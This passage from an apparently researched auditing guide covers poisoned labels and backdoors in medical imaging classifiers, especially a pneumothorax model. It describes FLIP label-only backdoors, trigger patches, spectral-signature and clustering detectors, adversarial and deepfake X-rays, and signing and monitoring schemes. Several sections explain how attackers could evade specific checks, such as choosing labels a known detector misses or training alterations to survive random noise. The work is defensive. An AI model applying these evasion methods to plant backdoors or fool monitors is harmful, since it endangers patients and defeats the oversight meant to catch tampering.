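The entropy peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model becomes certain. For each image, the method counts the entropy as positive when the model's prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then adds up these values over all rounds of training. It flags the images with the lowest totals as suspect.

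With this formula, a film can look more suspicious when the model stays undecided but leans slightly against the label than when it firmly contradicts the label. If a film is labelled "healthy" and the model gives it a 55% chance of pneumothorax, that round adds −0.69 to the total, whereas a 99% chance adds only −0.06. The method still works in many cases because, as Li and colleagues observed, models usually stay uncertain about mislabelled images throughout training.

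Li and colleagues also ran the most realistic of these tests, using CheXpert to look for report-derived labels that differed from the majority opinion of five radiologists. Their method achieved an F1 score of 83.6%, compared with 68.9% for confident learning. But some of those "errors" were probably disagreements, since other radiologists often disagree with a narrow majority, as Elangovan and colleagues showed. Li and colleagues say their method is not designed for cases where annotators disagree. On skin images where 10% of the labels had realistic errors, its F1 score was only 47.8%.

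In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that no method was best everywhere, because the ranking changed with the type of noise, the number of classes, the model and the length of training. One combination was always near the top in their tests. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all rounds of training, then measures how far the probability of the strongest competing diagnosis exceeds that of the labeled one. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of errors to expect could reasonably start with this combination, as long as the model itself is trustworthy.

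### Use features from a model that never saw the labels

An October 2026 study by Dey and Islam tested checks against FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the training labels, so an auditor who examined only the images would find nothing wrong. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data that contains a normal backdoor, with triggers in the images. Software then searches for changes to the original images' labels that would push a new model through similar stages of training. In one experiment with 3% of labels changed, the new model misclassified 99.7% of test images containing the trigger, although it had never seen the trigger in training.

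In another experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify dog photographs containing the trigger as cats. The researchers ran the same nearest-neighbour check, with the same labels, on features from different models.

| Source of the features | AUROC for finding changed labels |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same kind of network as the poisoned model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

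On the poisoned model's features, the check was barely better than chance. That model had learned to treat the relabelled dogs as cats, so their nearest neighbours were often cats, whose labels matched the false ones. The third row is a control, since an auditor who had correct labels wouldn't need to check them. It shows that this type of network produces good features for this check unless it has learned false labels.

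The poisoned model's loss identified changed labels better than its features did, but still poorly. To catch 90% of the changed labels in the dog experiment, an auditor would have had to discard 29,393 correctly labelled images using the loss, compared with 2,082 using the class-average check on DINOv2 features. The medical methods that track a model's training might have the same weakness, because their developers tested them on mistakes and random changes, not on labels chosen to plant a backdoor.

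All of these images came from CIFAR-10. DINOv2 had learned from similar everyday pictures on the web, and could already classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing each with its nearest neighbours. It may not distinguish a small pneumothorax from a normal lung edge nearly as well. Dey and Islam raise this limitation and did not test medical scans.

Li and colleagues tested a similar check on the CheXpert chest X-rays, but only for honest errors. It looks at nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's features, and its F1 was 70.3%, slightly better than confident learning but well behind the best method in their comparison. An auditor can test directly whether the check transfers by taking cases whose true labels are known, changing some of the labels, and counting how many of the changes the check finds. The changed cases should include doubtful films as well as random ones,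 since an attacker would probably prefer the doubtful ones.

### Judge a check by the retrained model

A good detection score did not always lead to a safe model. Dey and Islam deleted the images that each check ranked as most suspicious, trained a new model on the rest, and measured how often the trigger still worked. In the dog experiment, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check (0.959 versus 0.951). But when they deleted the same number of images using each check, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% of the time after the class-average check.

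AUROC depends on the order of the whole list, but deletion affects only the top of it. A check can have a high AUROC because it ranks most correct labels well below most false ones, yet still put many correct labels in the first few thousand places. An auditor with time to review 500 films should ask how many of the top 500 labels are likely to be wrong.

Attacks were also harder to remove when the two classes looked alike. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the images an attacker could relabel without raising the nearest-neighbour score above 0.5, which are those with at least half of their neighbours already in the attacker's chosen class. They then used the class-average check to delete suspicious images.

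| Attack | Images that could be relabelled unnoticed | Trigger works, no deletion | Trigger works, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks read as deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars read as trucks | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats read as dogs | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs read as cats | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Deletion removed the backdoor only when no such images existed. When there were any, their number made no difference. The result for zero rests on a single pair of classes, and some of the remaining 24.3% for dogs is ordinary confusion, because a model trained on correct labels mistook 6.1% of the marked dogs for cats. Still, a faint pneumothorax looks far more like a healthy lung than a truck looks like a deer, so an auditor should expect a medical attacker to have some such images to use. An auditor can easily make the same count for X-rays by counting the films with a confirmed pneumothorax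 whose neighbours are at least half "healthy".

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew which check the auditor used and picked labels that it would miss. The class-average check, which had protected the models best until then, found only 1.4% of the labels chosen to evade it, while the cruder nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of them. But switching to a check the attacker had not anticipated did not clearly produce a safer model. In one comparison, the unanticipated check caught 45.0% of the changed labels and the anticipated one caught 28.4%, but the trigger's success rate differed by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance.

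### Look for a hidden group within a class

The usual backdoor can also leave traces in the model's features. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to films of collapsed lungs and labels them "healthy". The model learns to call a film healthy if it shows either clear lungs or the mark, and the marked films may form a separate group in its features. Two standard methods search for such a group. Both need features from the suspect model, because a model that never learned the trigger would not be expected to group the marked films together. When Dey and Islam applied one of these methods to DINOv2's features instead of the poisoned model's, its AUROC within the attacked class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

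The first method, spectral signatures, takes all the films in one class and finds the direction in which their features vary most. For film *i*, with features *aᵢ*, class average *ā* and main direction *v*, the score is:

*sᵢ* = [(*aᵢ* − *ā*) · *v*]²

A film's score is its squared distance from the class average, measured along the direction *v*. Suppose nine ordinary films are at 0 along *v* and one marked film is at 10. The average is 1, so each ordinary film scores 1 and the marked one scores 81.

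The second method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups so that every film is in the group whose centre is closest. It treats the smaller group as suspicious. But the software always finds two groups, even in a class nobody has touched, so the method needs a limit on how large a suspicious group can be. With *m* films in the smaller group and *n* in the class, a limit of 35% means:

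flag the smaller group only if *m*/*n* ≤ 0.35

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, published in September 2026, Suresh Tamang tested both methods with this limit, and also a combined score that gives equal weight to a film's spectral rank within its class and to whether clustering flagged it. Tamang used 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel white square near one corner. In the chest X-ray test, the backdoor made the model classify pneumonia films as normal if they contained the square. The figures below are averages over five runs.

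| Images | Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Trigger works | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
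| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering found nearly every poisoned image at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it found nearly all of them at a 5% rate and none at 10%, even though the backdoor worked almost perfectly.

The likely cause is the 35% limit. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes starts with 10% of the images. When the attacker moves another 10% of the dataset into one class, the poisoned share of that class is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10), or 50%. If clustering separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, each group contains about half of the class, so the smaller one is too large to count as suspicious. At 5% poisoning, the share was 33%, just under the limit. Tamang confirmed that the method flagged no images in any of the five runs at 10% poisoning, but did not check whether the two groups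 matched the poisoned and clean images.

Raising the limit to 50% would not help, because the smaller of two groups never contains more than half of the films, so the method would flag a group in every class. The auditor can check the class sizes instead. An attacker has to enlarge the target class by more than half to exceed the 35% limit, and in the CIFAR-10 test the class grew from 5,000 images to 10,000. A hospital that reports twice as many cases of a disease as the year before needs investigating anyway. The limit is less of a problem when the target class is "healthy", because that class is usually so large that an attacker would struggle to add enough images to make up a third of it.

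Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed in the same test. A possible explanation is that the formula scores each film by its squared distance from the average, which can't separate two groups of equal size because the average is halfway between them. For example, if five ordinary films are at 0 along the main direction and five marked films are at 10, the average is 5 and all ten films score 25. This fits the way the AUROC fell on CIFAR-10 as the poisoned share of the class approached one half.

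The methods also raised false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, about 3% of the dataset each time. It flagged none in the other three runs or in all five runs on clean X-rays, and Tamang could not explain the difference. An auditor should train the model several times and check whether the same films are flagged each time. Requiring both methods to agree is a way to avoid false alarms, but it can miss many poisoned images. In one X-ray run, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the two methods agreed on only 145 of them.

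A clinical chest X-ray has far more detail than a 28-by-28-pixel image, and a real attacker would probably choose something less obvious than a white square. Clustering and spectral signatures also did badly when the attack changed only labels. In Dey and Islam's truck experiment, they had to discard 8,630 and 11,145 clean images, respectively, to catch 90% of the changed labels, while the class-average check on DINOv2 features discarded 69.

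### How far published tests of defences can be trusted

These gaps are common in backdoor research. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using each defence's default settings. They tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger still succeeded 79.6% of the time, averaged over several attacks and networks. Another defence, Metasift, almost eliminated the attacks on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection, while accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to about 13% even when there was no attack.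 Tuning the settings might have improved these results, but an auditor who doesn't know what the attack looks like would have little basis for choosing them.

Passing tests like these does not prove that a model has no backdoor. A vendor that reports a clean result should also report which triggers, poisoning rates and images it used in testing, and how accurate the model was with the defence in place and no attack.

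### Why honest borderline cases look suspicious

The label checks all compare a label with the labels of similar images or with a model's predictions. When a film is borderline, similar images will have mixed labels and a model will be unsure about it, even if nobody has made a mistake.

If 1,000 films that 80% of radiologists would call positive are each labelled by one honest reader, about 800 will be labelled "pneumothorax" and 200 "healthy". If the 20 nearest neighbours of each film come from the same group, about 16 of them will be labelled "pneumothorax", so a cutoff of 0.5 will flag nearly all of the 200 "healthy" labels and almost none of the others. Those "healthy" labels are minority opinions, and some of them may be right. For films that split radiologists evenly, either label has about a 41% chance of being flagged.

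If an attacker relabels films in this group, the false labels produce more flags of the same kind. The number that can go undetected depends on how often the readers disagree, as the earlier miss-rate calculations showed.

If the vendor deletes the 200 flagged films, the remaining 800 all have the label "pneumothorax". The retrained model will learn that such films are always positive, even though one radiologist in five would disagree. The vendor would also lose about two in five of the evenly split films. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that a classifier is likely to be most useful on difficult cases, which are the cases that deletion removes from its training.

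Rare conditions can disappear from the dataset altogether. If a dataset contains only eight films of one condition, at most seven of each film's 20 neighbours can share its label, so the check will flag all eight films, however clear the diagnosis is. Ma and colleagues found that uneven class sizes also caused persistent problems for training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels.

Changing the cutoff doesn't solve this, because in loss-based methods a strict cutoff rejects many difficult images with correct labels and a lenient one accepts many wrong labels. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off and suggest checking whether the model's confidence in the given label grows faster during training than its confidence in any other label, which they usually saw only when the given label was correct. This may help with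 an image that is difficult for the network but clear to an expert, though it can't show which label is correct when the image doesn't contain enough information to decide.

### Delete, relabel or review

Chaudhry and colleagues argue for deleting suspicious images, since losing some correct examples from a large dataset may do less harm than keeping a wrong label. They mislabelled a random 10% of a chest X-ray collection, removed the images ALED flagged, and retrained the model. Its errors on a clean test set fell by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% after cleaning with confident learning. However, because the mislabelled images were chosen at random, many were clear cases, and the test did not measure how deletion affected borderline ones.

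Software can also correct labels automatically, as Werner and colleagues did for Galar, a collection of about 3.5 million capsule endoscopy images. Their software changed 31,650 labels and removed another 167,709 images. On the original test set, the F1 score for finding abnormalities rose from 53.7% without cleaning to 64.2% with corrected labels and 71.6% with filtering. Automatic correction is riskier in an audit because it replaces a person's label with a model's prediction. If the model was trained on poisoned labels, it could spread the attacker's errors to new images.

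In one run, Werner and colleagues also removed the images their software had found suspicious from the test set. The share of the model's alarms that were correct rose from 73.0% to 89.9%, while its sensitivity fell from 70.3% to 68.1%. The training data was the same, and the main change was to the test set. An auditor should therefore ask for results on the full test set and correct its labels by expert review, without dropping the difficult cases.

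Three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 of the 500 Galar images that the software ranked as most likely to be mislabelled. At least two of the three agreed that the label was wrong on 78 images, and the other 22 labels were correct. The software had flagged 70 of the 100 as wrongly labelled "normal", and the doctors found abnormalities in 49 of those. The software was probably right less often about the roughly 199,000 images it changed or removed, because the reviewed images were among the most suspicious. All three reviewers were co-authors of the study, and two had helped to create the dataset.

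Expert review takes more time, but the software makes it manageable. In Zhang and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, reviewers would have had to check 980 images, or 9.1% of the collection. When the researchers restored the correct labels to these images, the share of wrong labels fell from 6% to 1.5%. The retrained model's best accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%, close to the 96.57% it reached with perfect labels. That gain is only about 8 of the 1,400 test images, and it depends on reviewers making no mistakes. The list of 488 false labels is more useful for an audit, because investigators could compare it with the edit log.

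For a clinical model, review is the best default. The reviewers should reread the flagged films without knowing which ones the software flagged, and the auditor should add their opinions to the record without overwriting the original label. If the reviewers still disagree, the film should stay in the training set with a probabilistic label. Deletion makes more sense for images that someone has altered, such as by adding a trigger. But the vendor should still keep a copy of the data from before any deletions or corrections, because a deleted film or a corrected label may be the only evidence of who tampered with it.

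Reviewers also need to see some images that the software did not flag. Rafferty and Rajan recommend that experts check representative subsets of a dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong, since relabelling a large collection by hand is impractical. In the retinal study, 160 false labels remained among the 9,808 photographs that the software had passed. A reviewer who checked a random 200 of those photographs would expect to find about three false labels, which would show that the software had missed some but not whether they had anything in common. If the reviewer found ten, the auditor would know that the software was missing far more than its developer had reported, and could draw a larger sample from each hospital to find out where the errors came from.

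## Check incoming cases for altered images

When a new film reaches the pneumothorax model, nobody knows the correct diagnosis yet, so the hospital can't test the model's answer. It can still check the image for alteration before the software releases a result. One check shows whether the file has changed since the scanner made it. Others look for signs of alteration in how the model responds to the film, or rely on a radiologist to notice that something looks wrong. None of these checks requires the correct diagnosis, so the hospital can use them even when doctors disagree about it.

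### Compare the file with its fingerprint

The hospital can check whether an image has changed since capture by comparing the digital fingerprint made at capture with that of the data the model receives, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest. A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a number that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

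A match shows that the model received exactly the file the scanner produced, which rules out noise or a fake tumour added in the archive. A mismatch may be innocent, because software that compresses the image or corrects a misspelled name also changes the fingerprint. The hospital can avoid some of these false alarms by fingerprinting only the pixels, but then the check won't detect if someone attaches the image to another patient's record.

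An attacker who can edit both the image and the stored fingerprint can make them match. A digital signature prevents this by signing the fingerprint with a private key that only the scanner should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make a new one. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reports that DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has allowed signatures since 2001. They are stored in the image file.

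A signature does not protect against anything that happens before signing, such as choosing a favourable film or putting a patch on the camera lens. The private key is another weak point. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft update to the standard by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, notes that service or installation engineers typically set up the key. An engineer who kept a copy could alter an image and sign it again.

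The auditor also needs to know which parts of the file the signature covers. Under the draft, a scanner's signature must cover at least the pixels, equipment details, and image and study identifiers, but it need not cover the patient's name. A second kind of signature, which a technician or doctor adds when approving an image, also covers the details that person could check on the screen.

### Find out which scanners sign their images

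In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that most imaging devices did not support digital signatures. The draft update, which a DICOM working group first read in March 2026, would still leave signing optional, even for products that support it. It would also add newer algorithms, because some systems still use old ones such as SHA-1, and researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

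An auditor can find out whether a scanner supports digital signatures from its conformance statement, in which the manufacturer lists the parts of the DICOM standard that the product follows. The DICOM (2026) template has a section for signatures, which manufacturers must mark "N/A" if the product has none. But the hospital may never have switched on the signatures a product supports, so the auditor should also change one pixel in a signed test image, send it to the model, and see whether anything blocks it.

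If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can get an altered image accepted by removing its signature, as Eichelberg and colleagues point out. The hospital can prevent this by listing the scanners that sign their images and holding back any unsigned image labeled as coming from one of them.

For scanners that can't sign images, Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal to put a small computer between the scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes. This protects the image from then on, but the computer would also sign an image that someone had altered on the way from the scanner. A hospital without signatures can still record a fingerprint of each image when the archive first receives it, then check that it still matches when the model reads the file. That would reveal tampering inside the archive, as long as the attacker can't edit the list of fingerprints.

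Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures because they hide information in the pixels. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) recommends adding both when the image is captured. But watermarks slightly degrade the image. Eichelberg and colleagues found no standard for them and warn that if only some training images have a watermark, a neural network may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

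### Look for unusual features

If the hospital has no fingerprint to compare, it has to look for evidence of tampering in the image itself. Noise too faint for people to see can still greatly change the features a network calculates from an image. A detector can therefore measure how far a new image's features are from those of genuine images.

One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, the distance is:

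*D* = √[Σ (*fⱼ* − *μⱼ*)² / *σⱼ*²]

*fⱼ* is the film's value for feature *j*, and *μⱼ* and *σⱼ* are that feature's average and standard deviation among genuine films. Suppose a model has two features, with averages of 5 and 20 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. A film with values of 8 and 25 has a distance of √(3² + 1²), or 3.2, so a detector with a cutoff of 3.0 would flag it. If the features follow a normal distribution, that cutoff would also flag about 1% of genuine films. The full version of the formula also allows for features that rise and fall together.

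Early results suggested that altered medical images might be easy to catch this way. Watson and Al Moubayed report in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* that Xingjun Ma and others found two existing detectors also worked on medical images. One measured how unusual an image's features were, and the other how uncertain the model was.

Watson and Al Moubayed later noted that these detectors depend heavily on the model's design and that most need retraining for each new type of attack. They also noted that a detector that measures distance from the training data flags any unfamiliar image, so images from a new scanner could set off false alarms. An attacker who knows which features a detector measures can also alter an image while keeping those features looking normal.

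Watson and Al Moubayed instead tried to detect altered images using explanations of the model's answers. Their software estimates how much each pixel contributed to a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. In the paper's examples, the important pixels were clustered in the chest on genuine X-rays and scattered on altered ones. A network trained on explanations for both kinds of X-ray distinguished them with 100% accuracy for two types of attack. However, it also flagged genuine X-rays that the model had misdiagnosed, so an alarm could mean an ordinary model error rather than an attack.

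The researchers also built detectors trained only on explanations of genuine films, that flag anything different. These detectors suit hospitals better, because hospitals can't collect examples of an attack nobody has seen yet.

### Add random noise and run the model again

Noise that fools a model has to be precise, so a detector can try to disrupt it by adding faint random noise to each incoming film and running the model again. The score should barely change if the film is genuine. If the film was altered, the random noise may spoil the attacker's pattern, and the score should move back towards its value before the alteration.

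In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested this on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. They trained three networks on each collection to separate healthy from diseased images, then altered the test images with four standard attacks. Three of the attacks had a strength of 0.1% to 1% of the brightness range. The detector's random noise had a standard deviation of 3%, which was stronger than these attacks but still small compared with the image. The detector added noise eight times and took the median result, in case one random pattern had a large effect.

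An alarm goes off when adding noise changes an image's score by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on genuine images. If that standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. A film whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.89 passes. Suppose an attacker has altered a film of a collapsed lung so that it scores 0.45. If noise brings the score back up to 0.80, the change of 0.35 sets off an alarm.

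On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. The share it caught ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, depending on the combination of attack, network and image collection. These figures exclude images the model misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis.

The attacks were also fairly easy to undo. They stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, so many of the altered images were probably just past the threshold, where a small disturbance could push them back. An attacker could instead continue until the model was confident in the wrong answer, as it was in the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues.

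Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that designing an attack that survives random noise is difficult, but they did not test one. An attacker who expected the check could add random noise while designing the alteration and keep only the changes that still worked. A detector generally gives less protection than it appears to in tests against attackers who don't know about it.

The researchers acknowledge that the method will be weaker against patches, which a little noise does not disrupt. It will probably also be weaker against a realistic tumour painted into the image, which would still look like a tumour after the noise is added.

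### Ask about the films left out of the best result

In its best result from a separate test, the detector caught 98.0% of altered chest X-rays and flagged 1.8% of genuine ones. The researchers got this result after discarding 195 of the 624 test images and keeping only those for which the model's original score was close to the correct answer. They write that discarding low-confidence images can raise detection to 100%, but give no counts for that figure.

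The discarded films matter most to an auditor because they probably include many of the borderline cases. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska don't give a detection rate for them, but subtracting the published counts shows that the detector caught about 117 of the 195, or 60%, assuming the alarm threshold was the same throughout. The table divides the discarded films into those the model read correctly but with less confidence and those it had misread before any attack.

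| Model's reading before the attack | Films | Altered versions caught | Genuine versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 429 | 98% | 1.8% |
| Correct but less confident | 128 | 80% | 7.0% |
| Wrong | 67 | 22% | 2.4% |
| All films | 624 | 86% | 3.0% |

The 22% is hard to interpret. An attacker doesn't need to alter a film that the model already misreads, so many of those "altered" versions may have been almost unchanged. This test also included failed attacks, which a detector has no need to catch. The second row is therefore a better guide to borderline films. In that row, the detector missed one in five of the altered versions, compared with one in 50 when the model was confident. It also flagged genuine films about four times as often.

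The researchers discarded films using the correct label and the model's score on the unaltered image. A hospital has neither when an altered film arrives, so it could not discard films in the same way. It could send every film with an uncertain score to a radiologist, but this would miss an alteration that made the model confident in the wrong answer.

A model can also be confident about a film that radiologists disagree on, or unsure about one that they all find easy. So an auditor should ask the vendor to test the detector on films that several radiologists have read independently, and to report results separately for films they agreed on and films they didn't.

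### Ask radiologists whether the image is real

A radiologist might notice changes to the anatomy in an image that a noise-based detector would probably miss. Zhou and colleagues tested this with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained software to add signs of cancer to normal images and remove them from images of breasts with cancer, then showed the altered images to a diagnostic model and five breast imaging specialists.

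The model had correctly classified 363 of the original test images. The altered versions fooled it in 251 of these cases (69.1%). Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, while adding one worked in 209 of 319. Removing a cancer is also more dangerous for patients, because a woman whose cancer has disappeared from the image may not get a biopsy.

The specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They then saw 100 pairs of original and altered images, along with a picture of the differences, but no other explanation. Finally, they judged another 440 mammograms. The table shows how often each reader recognised altered images before and after training, and how often they failed to recognise genuine ones. The second figure includes the few "unsure" answers.

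| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before | After | Genuine images not recognised, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

Two readers clearly improved at spotting altered images, two stayed about the same and the least experienced got worse. On average, recognition of altered images rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of genuine images that readers failed to recognise as genuine rose from 17% to 22%. More thorough training might work better, since these readers had to work out for themselves what to look for.

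An earlier round was closer to ordinary practice, where nearly every image is genuine. The five readers judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all were real. On average, they failed to recognise 29% as genuine, and three of them failed to recognise at least 40%. The images had a lower resolution than clinical mammograms, which may have made them look less natural, although the readers had already seen 100 genuine examples at that resolution.

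More recent studies have tested images from general-purpose AI systems that anyone can use. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones made with an OpenAI model and a Google model. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and called 7.6% of the real ones synthetic.

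Radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes that AI systems generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by modifying a real, normal X-ray. Synthetic pneumothoraces were the easiest of the four conditions to spot, at 55.2% across both methods, possibly because the AI systems struggled to draw the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

Someone could use this method to add signs of disease to their own normal X-ray. The fake would keep much of their anatomy, so it might also pass a comparison with their earlier X-rays.

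Wang and colleagues then placed each modified film that a radiologist had missed next to a real film showing the same condition, and asked the radiologist which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly 79.1% of the time for one AI system and 84.4% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Having a real film for comparison helps, but in practice a radiologist doesn't know that exactly one of two films is fake.

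Experts also did poorly on other kinds of scan. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, a study of scans that show bone activity, four expert readers averaged 47.7% accuracy at telling real images from synthetic ones, about the same as guessing. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic MRI images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of real ones.

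In the study of fake X-rays from ChatGPT and RoentGen, radiologists who knew that some images were fake distinguished them from real ones with individual accuracies of 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT set and 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set. Four AI systems were also unreliable, with accuracies of 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT set. RSNA lists features that revealed the fakes, such as very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that were too symmetrical, but these may disappear as image generators improve.

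### Work out the false alarms per day

All of these tests used a far higher share of altered images than a hospital would expect to see. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 80% of the films were synthetic. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate will flag far more unaltered images than altered ones.

Suppose a busy hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day and attacks are rare, with one film in 100,000 altered. The hospital would receive one altered film every 200 days on average. If the noise-based detector matched its published average performance, it would flag 3.0% of genuine films, or 15 a day. Over 200 days, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms and have a 94.8% chance of flagging the one altered film.

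The chance that any particular alarm is real depends on the share of altered films *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*:

chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With the numbers above, this is about 1 in 3,200. If radiologists checked every film and performed as they did in the study by Wang and colleagues, they would raise 38 false alarms a day, and about 1 alarm in 17,000 would be real. Radiologists would probably suspect fewer films in ordinary work than in a study about fakes, but they would then miss more altered ones.

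For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one genuine film in 105,000. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks. Such a low rate would also be difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that it was below one in 100,000, the vendor would have to test about 300,000 genuine films without a single false alarm, whereas the chest X-ray test set in the noise study had 624 films.

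False alarms would also be more common among less confident readings. In the test with the discarded films, these readings accounted for 23% of the films that the model read correctly, but 53% of the false alarms on those films. If the hospital withheld the model's result after every alarm, it would withhold it most often on difficult films.

Whether 15 alarms a day is too many depends on how long each takes to check. If an investigator spends ten minutes on each, that adds up to two and a half hours a day, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously before a real one arrives. If the scanner keeps its own copy of each film, software can fetch it and compare fingerprints in seconds. A mismatch in the pixels would justify holding the result and keeping both files for an investigation. The remaining alarms could go to a radiologist, who would read the film without seeing the model's answer,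 since matching pixels would rule out tampering after capture.

Before relying on any detector, the hospital should run it for several months, recording alarms without acting on them. At 500 films a day, six months would provide about 90,000 films from the hospital's own scanners and patients. Unless an attack was already under way, nearly all of the alarms would be false, so the hospital would learn how many false alarms to expect each day and which scanners and kinds of film produce most of them.

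## Monitor the deployed model without reliable labels

The pneumothorax model can give wrong answers even when every film it receives is genuine, because someone may have replaced the model or poisoned its latest update. A hospital would normally notice this by comparing the model's answers with diagnoses, but trustworthy diagnoses arrive late, only for some patients, or never. Few hospitals have much practice at working around this. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms. They found few reports of practical experience elsewhere. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did no monitoring, largely because their projects were still at an early stage.

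An auditor can choose among several substitutes for a diagnosis. Each depends on something the auditor must trust, and an attacker who controls that thing can defeat the method.

### Test the scores with temporary labels

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, introduced a method called SUDO, short for pseudo-label discrepancy. It tests whether cases with similar scores really belong to the same class. For the pneumothorax model, it would work like this:

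1. Run the model on recent unlabelled films and record each score.
2. Group the films by score, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. Take a sample from one group and temporarily label every film in it "pneumothorax". Add the same number of training films with the trusted label "healthy".
4. Train a small new classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Measure that classifier's AUROC on held-out films with trusted labels.

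The auditor then repeats steps 3 to 5 with the temporary label "healthy", using training films of pneumothorax for comparison, and subtracts the second AUROC from the first. If nearly all films that scored above 0.9 show a pneumothorax, the first classifier learns to tell pneumothorax from healthy films and might reach 0.85. The second has to separate pneumothoraces from other pneumothoraces, so it stays near 0.50, and the difference is 0.35. If the group is an even mixture of diseased and healthy films, both classifiers do about equally well and the difference is close to zero. A difference near zero among the highest-scoring films would suggest that a high score no longer means disease.

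Kiyasseh and colleagues first tested SUDO on skin images, using two models with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on their own data but only 0.56 and 0.67 on 656 images from Stanford. Across ten ranges of model scores, SUDO values correlated with the share of malignant lesions, with absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.76 (a figure caption gives 0.94 for the first). SUDO also ranked the two models correctly without using the Stanford labels. The SUDO value was 0.60 for patients with the lightest skin and 0.58 for those with the darkest. Checking against the labels confirmed that the models did worse on dark skin, but an auditor could hardly act on a gap of 0.02 alone.

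The second test used 85,054 images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that contributed no training data. The correlation was 0.79.

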